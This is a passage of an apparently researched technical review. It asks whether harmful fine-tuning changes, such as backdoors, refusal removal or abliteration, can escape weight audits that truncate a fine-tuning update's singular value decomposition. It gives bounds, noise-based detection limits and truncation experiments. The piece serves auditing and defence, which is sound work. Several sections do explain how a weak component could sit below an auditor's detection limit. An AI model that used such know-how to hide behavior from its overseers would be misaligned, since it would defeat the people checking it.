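# Can Harmful Behavior Hide in the Low-Energy Tail of a Fine-Tuning Update?

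## Fine-tuning updates, their singular values and the audits that read them

Fine-tuning trains an existing language model further, usually on a much smaller dataset, to change how it behaves. Developers now release the weights of many models, and other people fine-tune and republish them, rarely with the training data. If the original (the base model) is public, an auditor can subtract its weights from those of the fine-tuned model and examine what changed. In this kind of inspection, called a weight audit, the auditor looks for harmful changes in the weights, and so doesn't need the training data or have to guess which prompt would reveal the harmful behavior.

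The difference between the fine-tuned and original weights is as large as the model, so auditors often break it into pieces, rank them by size and keep only the biggest. They don't examine the smaller pieces, which can number in the thousands for a single matrix. If they find nothing wrong in the biggest pieces, could a harmful behavior still be in the smaller ones?

Two kinds of harm come up most often. A backdoor is behavior that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input; otherwise the model acts normally. The trigger can be a rare string or a topic, and the behavior can be anything from a fixed reply to compliance with harmful requests, as in the test models that Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, built. Refusal removal makes a model stop declining harmful requests, either through further training or through a direct edit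 of the weights known as abliteration. The edit strips out the internal direction along which the model represents refusal, and abliterated copies appear within days of a major release, according to Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*

### The update and its components

Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices, and each matrix turns one list of numbers (the activations coming in) into another (the activations going out). For any one of them the fine-tuning update, written ΔW, is the fine-tuned matrix minus the same matrix in the base model. Singular value decomposition splits ΔW into a sum of simple pieces:

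ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ σ₃ ≥ … ≥ 0

Each piece, called a singular component, has an input direction v, an output direction u and a strength σ, its singular value. The input directions are all at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. Petrowitsch and colleagues interpret v as a pattern in the incoming activations, u as the new output the matrix produces when that pattern is present, and σ as the gain. For an incoming activation x, each component therefore adds σ(v·x)u to the matrix's output.

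For example, let ΔW be the two-by-two matrix with rows (3, 3) and (1, −1). It maps the input (1, 1) to (6, 0) and the input (1, −1) to (0, 2). The two inputs are at right angles and so are the two outputs, so these pairs give the singular value decomposition. Dividing each output's length by its input's length, √2, gives the singular values σ₁ = 6/√2 ≈ 4.24 and σ₂ = 2/√2 ≈ 1.41. The stronger component has rows (3, 3) and (0, 0), the weaker one has rows (0, 0) and (1, −1), and they sum to ΔW.

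The energy of a component is its squared singular value, here 18 and 2. The energies always add up to the sum of the matrix's squared entries (9 + 9 + 1 + 1 = 20), so each component has an energy share, 90% for the stronger and 10% for the weaker.

In rank-k truncation, an auditor keeps only the k largest components of an update. These components are called the top, and the rest are called the tail. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) split updates this way in *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization* and test the two parts separately. They state at the outset that the names are "purely spectral", meaning that they don't imply anything about what either part does.

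The Eckart–Young theorem guarantees that the truncated update has the smallest total squared error of any matrix with at most k components. In the example, keeping one component leaves an error of 2 out of 20, the lowest possible for a one-component matrix. But total squared error weighs every input direction equally, whereas behavior depends on which inputs occur. The truncated update is exactly right on (1, 1), but on (1, −1) it outputs zero where the full update outputs (0, 2). If a backdoor's trigger produced (1, −1), the auditor would lose the whole backdoor despite keeping 90% of the energy.

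The number of components in an update depends on the kind of training. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter leaves the base weights frozen and trains a small add-on, the product of two thin matrices. Its update has at most a preset number of components (the adapter's rank), often 8, 16 or 64. Full fine-tuning may change every weight and has no such preset limit, so in practice the update has about as many components as the matrix has rows or columns, whichever is fewer. An auditor who keeps the top 20 components therefore discards nothing from a rank-16 adapter but nearly all the components of a full fine-tuning update.

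### How concentrated an update is

Several statistics summarize the singular values in one number, and they can give very different results for the same matrix. Stable rank is the total energy divided by the energy of the largest component. It lies between 1 and the ordinary rank and, unlike the ordinary rank, varies continuously with the matrix (see the textbook *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities*, 2015). A value near 1 means that one component dominates.

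Spectral entropy is −Σ p log p, where p is each component's share of the total. Its exponential, the effective rank, is a soft count of components. It equals 1 when a single component has everything, and the full number of components when all are equally strong. Some papers compute the shares from squared singular values, but many use the singular values themselves, which gives weak components more weight. The same choice affects simpler measures. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) measures concentration as σ₁ divided by the sum of all the singular values, which gives 75% for the matrix above, compared with 90% when the values are squared.

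The table sets the two-component example beside an update with one component of strength 10 and a hundred of strength 0.5.

| Statistic | Two components | One strong, 100 weak |
|---|---|---|
| Energy share of the largest component | 90% | 80% |
| Stable rank | 1.11 | 1.25 |
| Components needed for 90% of the energy | 1 | 51 |
| Effective rank, from energy shares | 1.4 | 4.1 |
| Effective rank, from singular values | 1.8 | 73 |
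| Components in all | 2 | 101 |

These two have nearly the same stable rank. More generally, *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) notes that stable rank can stay near 1 even when many directions are active, if one singular value dominates. Small perturbations barely change stable rank, which *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (2024) lists among its advantages, but this is a drawback for someone looking for a small perturbation.

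Real updates from full fine-tuning resemble the right-hand column but are flatter. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, trained every weight of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, on 10,000 instruction examples. On average, the largest component of a matrix's update held 4.2% of the energy, and 54% of the components were needed to reach 90%. In pure noise (the difference between two random initializations of the model), the largest component held 0.6%, and 72% of the components were needed to reach 90%. The noise had 4.5 times the stable rank of the update. The update to a second small model, SmolLM2-360M, was more concentrated, with 8.3% of the energy in the largest component and 44% of the components needed to reach 90%.

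So there are a few strong directions and a long tail, and the tail holds most of the energy. Suppose an audit keeps four components per matrix. No component can exceed the largest, so on the Qwen update the four together would hold at most 17% of the energy on average, and the audit would discard at least 83%. The term "low-energy tail" is a fair description of each component in the tail, but it can be quite wrong for the tail as a whole.

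These statistics also carry no information about directions. Altaf gave the base version of another model, Qwen3-0.6B, an artificial update with the same singular values as its real post-training update but random directions. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, fell from 59.5% to 5.8%. The real update produces the released instruct model, which scores 64.5%.

### Three meanings of "low-energy"

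For the question of what truncation misses, a "low-energy" component is one that is small relative to the others in the same matrix. People also use the term, or a similar one, for a whole matrix that changed little and for an update that is small everywhere. Evidence about one does not apply to the others.

Relative weight change is the usual measure of how much a matrix changed. *Reuse or Relearn?* (2026) defines it as the size of ΔW divided by the size of the original matrix, where size is the square root of the total energy. It can be close to zero even when one component holds nearly all of the change. An auditor who truncates each matrix separately keeps that component, because they keep k components from every matrix. An auditor who ranks the components of all matrices together might drop it. Hurtado's weight statistic raises a similar issue because it averages the largest component's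 energy share over matrices, so a matrix that hardly changed counts as much as one that changed a lot.

Whole updates differ in size by orders of magnitude. In OLMo 2 1B, a model whose developers released every training stage, Altaf found that supervised fine-tuning changed the weights by 9.8% of their size, while the later stages of preference training and reinforcement learning each changed them by less than half a percent. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared released models weight by weight and found that reinforcement learning left between 36% and 92% of the stored weights unchanged, against 0.6% to 18.8% for supervised fine-tuning. Part of that gap comes from rounding, since the storage format cannot register very small changes. Dividing an update by a thousand leaves every energy share unchanged, along with the stable rank and the entropy. A tiny update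 is therefore not the same as a low-energy tail, and its top singular directions may be perfectly legible.

### The update's tail and the base model's minor directions

The base model's weight matrices also have singular components, and much of the safety literature is about those. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) decomposes the model's weights, freezes the leading components because they carry its safety behavior, and trains new tasks in the smallest ones. *LoX* (2025) instead decomposes the update that safety training produced and examines its largest components, so the top components in the two papers belong to different matrices.

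The two rankings can be opposite. In the earlier example, suppose the base matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0, 10), so its strong component writes along the second output coordinate and its weak one along the first. The update's stronger component, which has 90% of the update's energy, writes entirely along the first coordinate, and its tail writes along the second.

Zhu and colleagues report that reinforcement learning steers its changes away from the principal directions of the base weights, while supervised fine-tuning targets them. An update can avoid the base model's principal directions and still be concentrated in a few components of its own, so this finding does not imply that reinforcement learning hides its effects where truncation discards them. *GRRR* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2026) offers a way to separate the two questions. It rewrites ΔW in the base matrix's own singular directions to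 show how much of the change rescales an existing input–output route, how much connects old inputs to different old outputs, and how much (in matrices that are not square) falls outside those directions altogether. These amounts do not depend on how the update's own components rank.

### Audits that truncate and audits that summarize

Truncating audits differ first in where they cut. Some keep a fixed number of components per matrix. Petrowitsch and colleagues keep four, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, keep twenty, and auditors have kept as few as one on AuditBench, a collection of models with deliberately planted habits. Others use a share, though not always of the same quantity. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, keep a set fraction of the components when they remove unwanted shortcuts from fine-tuned classifiers. *LSSF* (2026), a method for repairing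 safety after fine-tuning, sets its cut by a share of the singular-value entropy. An auditor could also keep enough components to reach 90% of the energy. Unlike a fixed number of components, that rule caps the share of energy left in the tail, but on an update like Altaf's it would mean keeping more than half of all the components.

Other audits use every component of the update. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues reduce the update of each of four attention matrices in one layer to five numbers: the largest singular value, the overall size, the concentration measure described above, the entropy, and a measure of how heavy-tailed the individual entries are. A simple classifier then takes the resulting twenty numbers as input. Hurtado's statistic also uses every component, because its denominator includes the tail.

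Some audits don't use singular values. In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train reference models to comply with harmful requests, to refuse them or to do harmless tasks. They then measure how closely an unknown update aligns with the average update of the harmful and the harmless groups. The audit in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) multiplies each vocabulary token's internal representation by ΔW and measures the length of the result, which should be unusually large for a trigger token. Raw lengths reflect the base model more than the fine-tune (the correlation between two unrelated harmless fine-tunes is 0.78), so the method scores each token against a small set of harmless fine-tunes.

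An audit that uses the whole update can still miss a weak component. In Hurtado's energy share, a component with 0.1% of the energy can change the result by at most about 0.1%. The token-length audit can, in principle, detect weak components more easily. The squared length of ΔWx is Σσ²(v·x)², so a component with a small σ can still show up if the token x aligns closely with v.

Truncation may lose information, so it needs a justification, and saving computation and storage is the weakest one. Fully decomposing every matrix in a large model is slow and produces a lot of output. In a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, keeping 20 components from each of two matrices per layer leaves 1,280 directions to store and monitor, compared with about 262,000 if all are kept. This justification doesn't apply to LoRA adapters. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues use a standard shortcut that replaces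 the full update with a 16-by-16 matrix that has the same nonzero singular values.

Noise is a better reason to discard the tail, though it depends on the update. Developers usually store weights in a format with eight significant bits, and subtracting two rounded matrices leaves rounding error spread thinly over every direction. Altaf simulated that error for released models. Only 3% of the components in OLMo 2's reinforcement learning stage, and 13% in its preference stage, were stronger than anything rounding alone could produce, so discarding the tail there loses little recoverable information. For most of the released pairs, between 91% and 100% of the components exceeded that level, so most of the tail was a real difference between the two models, whether or not it affected their behavior.

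The main reason for the practice is probably readability. Petrowitsch and colleagues translate each output direction into two ranked lists of vocabulary tokens, one for each sign, because a singular vector's sign is arbitrary. Four directions from each of two matrices make sixteen lists per layer, few enough for a person or another language model to read. At a width of 4,096, all the directions would make 16,384 lists per layer.

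## Theory: how much a low-energy component can do

As the two-by-two example showed, energy ignores which inputs occur, so it relates to behavior only as an average. If an input x has a fixed length and is equally likely to point in any direction, the mean squared length of the change ΔWx is

|x|² × (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …) / n

where n is the number of input coordinates. A component's energy share is therefore its share of the change over all conceivable inputs, most of which no text would ever produce. On the inputs that a model really receives, a component contributes σ² times the average of (v·x)², and that average can be far larger for one component than for another.

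Auditors can estimate these averages by running ordinary text through the model. The estimates would be a better guide than energy to a fine-tune's effect on ordinary text, but they wouldn't be a better guide to a backdoor, because ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger needs the worst case, which is the largest effect the discarded components could have on any input.

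### The most that a discarded tail can do

Suppose an auditor keeps the top k components. On an input x, each discarded component adds σ(v·x)u to the matrix's output. The output directions u are at right angles to one another, so by Pythagoras the squared length of the tail's total contribution is the sum of σ²(v·x)² over the discarded components. None of their singular values exceeds σₖ₊₁, the largest one discarded. The input directions v are at right angles too, so the terms (v·x)² add up to at most |x|². Together these facts give the tail bound:

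length of the tail's contribution ≤ σₖ₊₁ × |x|

An input that points exactly along the strongest discarded component reaches this limit, so no lower limit holds for every input. The limit doesn't depend on how many components are discarded.

The same argument, applied to the whole update, gives a minimum strength for any behavior. An update that turns the input x into an output change y must have a singular value of at least |y|/|x|. For the tail alone to produce y, σₖ₊₁ must be at least that large.

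Within a single matrix, a hundred weak components together can't produce as large an output as one strong component can from an input of the same length. Suppose an input of length 100 lies equally along 100 components, each with a singular value of 0.05. Each component receives a part of length 10 and outputs 0.5. These outputs are at right angles to one another, so their combined length is √100 × 0.5 = 5. A single component with a singular value of 0.05 would also output 5 if it received the whole input. Spreading a behavior across components within one matrix therefore does not lower the singular value it needs.

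*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (Evans and Tanner, 2026) derives the lowest-energy update to a single weight matrix that produces a chosen change in a network's output. For one input, this update has a single component with a singular value of exactly |y|/|x|, where x is the layer's input and y is the required change in the layer's output. For several inputs, it has at most as many components as there are inputs whose outputs change. The theorem assumes that the later layers can be inverted, at least locally, to convert a target for the final output into a target for this layer. Where they can't be, the formula gives only an upper limit on the size of the smallest update. Training also may not find the smallest update.

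Evans and Tanner also require that the outputs on all other inputs stay the same, which is roughly what a backdoor needs to go unnoticed. This requires a larger singular value, because an update that has no effect on ordinary inputs can respond only to the part of the triggered input at right angles to all of them. Suppose a triggered input has length 100 but that part has length 10. To change the output by 5, the update then needs a singular value of 0.5 rather than 0.05. In practice the requirement is softer, since a trainer can tolerate small side effects on ordinary inputs. Still, a weak component is less able to produce the change when the trigger's internal representation closely resembles that of ordinary text than when it is unusual.

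### A worked example

An update to a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix might have one singular value of 4, four of 1, 500 of 0.05, and the rest zero. The energies of the three nonzero groups are 16, 4 and 1.25. The 500 weak components hold 5.9% of the total of 21.25, so an auditor who keeps just enough of the largest components to reach 90% of the energy keeps the first five and drops all 500 weak ones.

An input of length 100 spread equally across all 4,096 directions has a component of 100/64 ≈ 1.56 along each. The change from the top is then 1.56 × √20 ≈ 7.0, and the change from the tail is 1.56 × √1.25 ≈ 1.7. The table compares this input with two others of the same length.

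| Input of length 100 | Change from the top five | Change from the tail |
|---|---|---|
| Equal amounts along every direction | 7.0 | 1.7 |
| Wholly within the tail's directions | 0 | 5.0 |
| Wholly along the strongest component | 400 | 0 |

The tail changes the output by 5.0 on the input aligned with it, almost three-quarters of the change the top five components make on the evenly spread input. An auditor who examined only those five components would predict no change on the aligned input.

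A single weak component can do this. Each of the 500 holds about 0.012% of the energy and adds less than 0.1 to the output on the evenly spread input. On an input entirely along its direction, the component adds the full 5.0, 64 times as much.

For an input of length 100, the tail can change this matrix's output by at most 5.0, while the strongest component can change it by up to 400. If the behavior needs a change of 50 at this matrix, the auditor can still rule out the tail without inspecting it.

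Energy also exaggerates the differences between components because it is the square of the singular value. A component with 1% of the largest component's energy has 10% of its singular value, so its greatest possible effect is 10% as large. In the Qwen2.5-0.5B update that Altaf measured, 79% of the components had singular values at least 10% as large as the largest.

### Absolute and percentage cutoffs

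An auditor can turn the tail bound into a rule by keeping every component whose singular value exceeds a fixed cutoff. The missed effect in that matrix is then at most the cutoff times the length of the input. To miss no change larger than 2 on inputs of length 100, the auditor needs a cutoff of 0.02, which keeps all 505 components in the worked example.

Keeping a percentage of the energy does not guarantee any fixed limit on the missed effect. If every singular value in the example were ten times as large, the energy shares would be the same, so a 90% rule would discard the same 500 components, but the largest missed effect would rise from 5 to 50.

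The result also depends on components unrelated to the behavior in question. Suppose only the first singular value changes, from 4 to 40, perhaps because the model learned some harmless skill more thoroughly. That component now has 99.7% of the energy, so the 90% rule keeps only that component and drops the four components of strength 1. The possible missed effect on an input of length 100 is now 100, although none of the discarded components has changed.

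Keeping a fixed number of components has the same weakness, but the auditor can remedy it with little extra computation by computing one more component than they intend to read and reporting its singular value. That value bounds the missed effect, whatever rule the auditor used to choose k.

An absolute cutoff is harder to choose than a percentage because it requires estimating how long the input vectors get and how large a change matters. Input length is easier to estimate. Many models normalize activations before they enter a block within a layer, which sets their length to about the square root of the width (64 for a width of 4,096) before a learned rescaling. The size of change that matters depends on how the rest of the network processes it.

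### When a small change flips a decision

For the last matrix in the network, the effect on the model's choice is easy to calculate. That matrix gives each option a score (in a language model the options are the possible next tokens), and the margin is the top option's lead over the runner-up. Evans and Tanner work out when truncating the matrix changes the choice. Let z be the input to the matrix, and let δ be the vector with 1 for the top option, −1 for the runner-up and 0 everywhere else. The discarded components contribute this much to the margin:

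sum over the discarded components of σ(δ·u)(v·z)

If the sum exceeds the margin, truncation flips the choice. Evans and Tanner state this for truncation of the whole weight matrix. The calculation is linear, so the result also holds when an auditor truncates only the update, taking σ, u and v from ΔW and the margin from the fine-tuned model.

Each term is the product of a strength and two alignments. The sum is zero if z lies entirely within the input directions the auditor kept, or if δ lies entirely within the kept output directions. A discarded component matters only if the input overlaps with its input direction and its output separates the two options.

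The condition compares only two options, but truncation could also let a third one overtake. The tail bound covers every pair of options, because δ always has length √2. The discarded components can therefore contribute at most √2 × σₖ₊₁ × |z| to one option's lead over another. If the margin is larger than this, truncation can't have changed the choice. When the final matrix is the one in the worked example, the limit is 7.1, which corresponds to a top token about 1,200 times as probable as the runner-up. Many next-token choices are closer than that, so the guarantee would cover only the confident ones.

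How strong an update must be therefore depends on how firmly the base model prefers its original choice. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, analyze this with the roles reversed: the base model has the backdoor, and someone trains a LoRA adapter on clean data in the hope of removing it. They consider a single linear classifier with inputs of length 1. Three fractions describe the situation:

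- b is the backdoor's lead on a triggered input, as a fraction of the largest lead that the base weights' top singular value would allow.
- c is the adapter's push toward the correct label on a clean input, as a fraction of the adapter's own largest possible effect.
- t is the most that adding the trigger can change that push, on the same scale as c.

If c is larger than t, the correct label wins on the triggered input whenever

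σ(adapter) > σ(base) × b / (c − t)

where each σ is the largest singular value, including any factor by which the user scales the adapter. Luong and Chen assume only that the backdoor's lead is at least b. The conclusion needs b to be the actual fraction, as it is here, because a firmer backdoor takes more to overcome.

With b = 0.3, c = 0.4 and t = 0.1, the adapter has to be stronger than the base weights. If t rises to 0.3, it has to be three times as strong as the base weights. If t reaches c, the argument doesn't guarantee that any strength will work. So an update needs both strength and alignment to undo a backdoor. Across the layers of the BERT and RoBERTa models that Luong and Chen tested, the adapters' largest singular values were far below those of the base weights. They conclude that LoRA training so often leaves backdoors in place because the adapters are weak and poorly aligned,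 and that the small number of components is not the main reason.

The same reasoning applies to a harmful update to a well-behaved base model. A weak component can't reverse a strong preference, however well it lines up with the input. It is more likely to change the output where the base model's preference is slight, such as on a request the model only just refuses.

### From one matrix to a whole model

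Behavior rarely depends on one matrix. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each layer adds its output to a running total that later layers read. Two matrices per layer write directly to this total, so a model with 32 layers has 64 of them. Suppose each has a discarded tail that can change its output by a length of up to 5. At that maximum, the 64 changes have a combined length of 320 if they all point the same way, and about 40 if their directions are unrelated.

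A behavior spread across many layers can have a smaller singular value in each layer than the single-matrix argument requires. Within one matrix, the components split a single input, and their outputs are orthogonal. Separate matrices each receive their own full-length input, and their outputs can point in the same direction.

Changes in early layers also alter what later layers receive. Take two matrices in a row, W₁ and W₂, with discarded tails T₁ and T₂. The auditor's version of the network differs from the real one by

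W₂T₁x + T₂W₁x + T₂T₁x

if W₁ and W₂ stand for the truncated versions. The first term is the early tail's contribution after the later matrix has acted on it, and W₂ can multiply its length by up to the largest singular value of W₂. With more layers, the worst case contains a product of such factors. If ten successive matrices could each stretch a vector tenfold, the limit would grow by a factor of ten billion. Real networks come nowhere near this, partly because normalization keeps activations within a certain range, but a guarantee has to allow for the worst case unless someone can prove that it doesn't occur.

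Evans and Tanner give a general bound that covers changes in several layers at once. A change to the weights can flip a choice only if the margin is at most √2 × L × (size of the change). The size is the square root of the change's total energy, and L is the fastest rate at which the scores can vary with the weights. The bound applies to any architecture, but L is hard to calculate for a large network, and the bound can be loose even when L is known. If the matrix in the worked example is the network's final matrix and z has length 100, then L is 100 and the tail's size is √1.25 ≈ 1.12. The general bound then guarantees an unchanged choice only for margins above 158, while the tail bound guarantees it for margins above 7.1.

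An absolute cutoff in every matrix therefore gives firm limits matrix by matrix, and only a weak one for the model as a whole.

### Components that noise can hide

The analysis so far assumes that the auditor chooses not to read the tail. If part of the update is random noise, even an auditor who reads everything may be unable to find some components. Random-matrix theory, which describes the typical singular values of large random matrices, gives the threshold for this.

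Suppose an n-by-n update is the sum of one meaningful component of strength θ and noise whose entries are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation s. For large n, the singular values of the noise alone fill the range from 0 to 2s√n, and the top of that range is called the noise edge. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, prove what happens to the largest singular value when someone adds the component:

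- If θ is greater than s√n, the largest singular value moves above the noise edge, to θ + s²n/θ. Its direction partly matches the true one, with a squared cosine of 1 − s²n/θ².
- If θ is s√n or less, the largest singular value stays at the noise edge, just as it would without the component. Its direction is at right angles to the true one, in the limit of large matrices.

For n = 4,096 and s = 0.001, the detection limit s√n is 0.064 and the noise edge is 0.128.

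| True strength of the component | Largest singular value observed | Squared cosine with the true direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.050 | 0.128 | 0 |
| 0.064 | 0.128 | 0 |
| 0.080 | 0.131 | 0.36 |
| 0.128 | 0.160 | 0.75 |
| 0.320 | 0.333 | 0.96 |

For a matrix with m rows and n columns, the detection limit becomes s(mn)^¼ and the noise edge s(√m + √n).

A component below the limit could still be harmful. If an input of length 100 lies along the direction the component responds to, a component of strength 0.064 changes the output by 6.4, all in one direction. The noise also changes the output by about 6.4 for any input of that length, but spreads the change over 4,096 directions, with roughly 0.1 in each. A later layer that reads the component's output direction therefore receives a signal 64 times as strong as the noise there, even though the auditor can't find the component by decomposing the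 matrix.

The limit applies to an auditor who doesn't know which directions to check. An auditor who guesses the right input direction v can measure the length of ΔWv, as the token-length audit does for each vocabulary token. In this idealized noise, the squared length of ΔWv averages 0.0041, with a standard deviation of about 0.00009. A component of strength 0.021 would raise the squared length by five standard deviations, so the auditor could detect components about a third as strong as the limit. An auditor who also guessed the output direction could detect even weaker ones. Cryptographic impossibility results differ from this limit because they rule out every efficient test for certain constructed backdoors.

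The exact numbers depend on the kind of noise. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi also analyze a random rotation matrix, whose singular values are all equal to 1. In that case, any added component, however weak, moves the largest singular value, so there is no detection limit. Their theorems also assume that the number of meaningful components stays fixed as the matrix grows and that the directions of these components are unrelated to the noise. Neither assumption is guaranteed to hold for a fine-tuning update.

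Some methods use the noise model to decide where to truncate. *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)* (Gavish and Donoho, 2013) derives the cutoff that recovers the meaningful part of a matrix with the least squared error. For a square matrix, this cutoff is (4/√3)s√n, or about 2.309s√n, which is somewhat above the noise edge. Just above the edge, noise rotates a component's direction so badly that keeping the component produces about five times as much squared error as dropping it. If s is unknown, the auditor can use 2.858 times the median singular value as the cutoff.

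With n = 4,096 and s = 0.001, the cutoff is 0.148, which excludes components whose true strength is below about 0.111. Such a component could change the output by up to 11 on an input of length 100. The rule is optimal for squared error, which again weighs all inputs equally. It was not designed to detect harmful behavior, and an auditor who wants to catch weak components should probably set the cutoff at the noise edge and accept some false leads.

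### How well real updates fit the noise model

In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) apply the Gavish–Donoho cutoff to fine-tuning updates. They treat each update as a few task-related components plus independent random noise left over from training, and remove the noise to restore abilities that fine-tuning damaged. As a check, they examined one 8,192-by-3,072 matrix from a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B. Thirty of its singular values were above the cutoff and 3,042 were below. The discarded part scored 94.0% for fit to the theoretical noise distribution, where 100% is a perfect fit.

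This support is weaker than it sounds, because the whole update, including the 30 strong components, scored 93.1%. The score measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and 30 values out of 3,072 can shift that gap by only about one percentage point. A score that barely changes when 30 components that clearly aren't noise are included can't rule out a few meaningful ones among the other 3,042. Actual noise in a matrix this large would also score much higher than 94%. Abro and Tahir acknowledge that their method removes small components "regardless of semantic importance" and can fail when the useful signal is spread thinly.

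The part they call noise also affects behavior. After they fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on a pronoun-resolution task, its refusal rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful prompts, fell from 88.0% to 75.5%. Removing the components below the cutoff raised it to 84.0%. Random noise could cause such a decline by disturbing the weights that support refusal, so this result doesn't contradict their model. But an auditor can't dismiss components just because their singular values look like noise.

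Other researchers use the noise model with reservations. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko--Pastur Distribution* (2026) divides trained weights into signal and randomness as a modeling device, without asserting that trained networks really have this form. *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (2025) notes that the noise distribution approximates trained weights in some cases. *Diffract* (Borodin, Krylova and colleagues, 2026) tracked the weights of language models through training. The singular values of the attention matrices matched the noise distribution at the start, but after about 100 billion tokens they had outliers and several narrow peaks that no standard random-matrix model explains. These three papers study whole weight matrices, which may be less noise-like than the updates to them.

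Altaf's measurements on released models suggest that updates have more structure than a handful of strong components. Depending on the model, an average of 22 to 243 singular values per matrix were larger than any that noise with the same total energy would produce. This count is conservative because it sets the noise threshold by treating all of the update's energy as noise.

Altaf's randomly oriented update ruined Qwen3-0.6B, and so did pure noise with the same energy in each matrix. The base model then solved fewer than 5% of the math problems, and the instruct model 11.9%. In the real post-training update, the components beyond roughly the strongest eighth hold 59% of the energy. If they were random noise, they would be about three-quarters as large as the noise that ruined the model, and would probably have done serious damage too. The instruct model works well, so the directions in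 the update's tail are probably not random with respect to the base weights, even if the tail's singular values look like those of random noise.

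## Truncation experiments on ordinary fine-tuned models

If the directions in an update's tail matter, removing the tail should change what the model does. Researchers test this by truncating each matrix's update, adding the truncated updates to the base weights and running the model. Most wanted to save storage or repair side effects, and nobody had planted anything harmful in the models they used. These experiments therefore give auditors a baseline for what ends up in the tail when no one is deliberately putting anything there.

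### Shortcuts that disappear with the tail

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data without being the reason for it. In CivilComments, a collection of online comments labeled for toxicity, mentions of identity groups often occur in toxic comments, so a model can learn to treat the mention itself as a sign of toxicity. It then makes more mistakes on comments that break the pattern. Sun and Troitskii measure a model's reliance on a shortcut as its accuracy on the majority group of examples minus its accuracy on the minority group.

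They trained every weight of three instruction-tuned models on CivilComments and on three datasets where the shortcut is shared wording. In MNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another; in QQP, whether two questions mean the same thing; and in FEVER, whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. In all three, a large overlap in words makes "yes" more likely. They then truncated each update to between 5% and 90% of its components, without further training.

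In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, some level of truncation narrowed the gap while lowering accuracy by less than two percentage points. The table gives the largest such reduction in the gap for each combination and, in brackets, the share of components kept.

| Dataset | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 68% (20%) | 42% (20%) | 60% (5%) |
| MNLI | 41% (5%) | 23% (10%) | 45% (5%) |
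| QQP | 45% (5%) | 45% (5%) | 38% (5%) |
| FEVER | 42% (20%) | 34% (15%) | 44% (10%) |

In the abstract, Sun and Troitskii claim a reduction of "up to 5×" on CivilComments for the same loss of accuracy, but these figures don't support it. A 68% reduction leaves 32% of the gap, which is a factor of 3.1, while a factor of five would require an 80% reduction. The plot for the same model shows about 0.3 of the gap remaining, which matches the table. Heavier truncation removed or even reversed the gap in some runs, but by then the model had nearly returned to the base. The range to use is therefore 23% to 68%, and it is a best case because Sun and Troitskii picked the most favorable truncation level for each combination. Picking the level this way requires group labels, although truncation itself doesn't.

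Two of their controls keep the same number of components but choose different ones. When they kept the weakest components, accuracy collapsed faster than the gap shrank, and keeping random components gave results in between. As a third control, they trained LoRA adapters of rank 16 to 256 on CivilComments to test whether any update with few components would do as well. At equal accuracy, the adapters had a larger gap than the truncated updates on all three models. Some low-rank adapters had a small gap, but only because they had learned the task less well.

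Sun and Troitskii explain the results with what they call the spectral-stratification hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, inputs that matter for the task align mostly with the input directions of the top components, and inputs that trigger the shortcut align mostly with those of the tail. The hypothesis concerns how the components rank, and they explicitly do not claim that shortcuts have little energy. Their updates would contradict such a claim. In the layers they measured, it took 73% to 78% of the components to reach 90% of the energy. The weakest 22% to 27% held the remaining 10%, and each stronger component held at least as much as their average. Keeping only the top 20% of components would therefore discard at least 30% of the energy, and probably closer to half.

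The singular values also looked nearly the same for every dataset on a given model, so an auditor with only those values could not have told which model had learned which shortcut.

### Selective removal or just a smaller update

Truncation makes an update smaller as well as simpler. Shrinking the whole update evenly would also move the model toward its base, which may never have had the shortcut. Sun and Troitskii did not compare truncation with even shrinking. The comparison is especially important because they measured accuracy on test sets with equal numbers from each group, where the shortcut does the most harm. A model that loses some skill along with the shortcut can therefore keep the same accuracy. They acknowledge that each reduction could reflect selective removal of the shortcut, a partial return to the base model, or a mixture.

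Abro and Tahir did compare truncation with shrinking the whole update, on a related problem. They fully fine-tuned two models on seven tasks each and tested each fine-tuned model on nine unrelated benchmarks. Fine-tuning lowered the score by at least three points in 30 of the 126 model-benchmark pairs. In those pairs, removing the components below their noise cutoff recovered 80.9% of the lost score on average, while shrinking the whole update by a single factor recovered 76.3%. The margins of error were four to five points, so the difference could be due to chance.

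Truncation was clearly better at preserving the gains that fine-tuning had produced on some unrelated benchmarks. It kept 73.1% of them, compared with 55.8% for the evenly shrunken update. Both methods kept about 97% of the accuracy on the fine-tuning task. So the ranking does separate some kinds of change from others, but it doesn't account for all of the repair. The same probably holds for the shortcuts, where some of the 23% to 68% would likely remain with an evenly shrunken update.

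### When a marker is the only thing to learn

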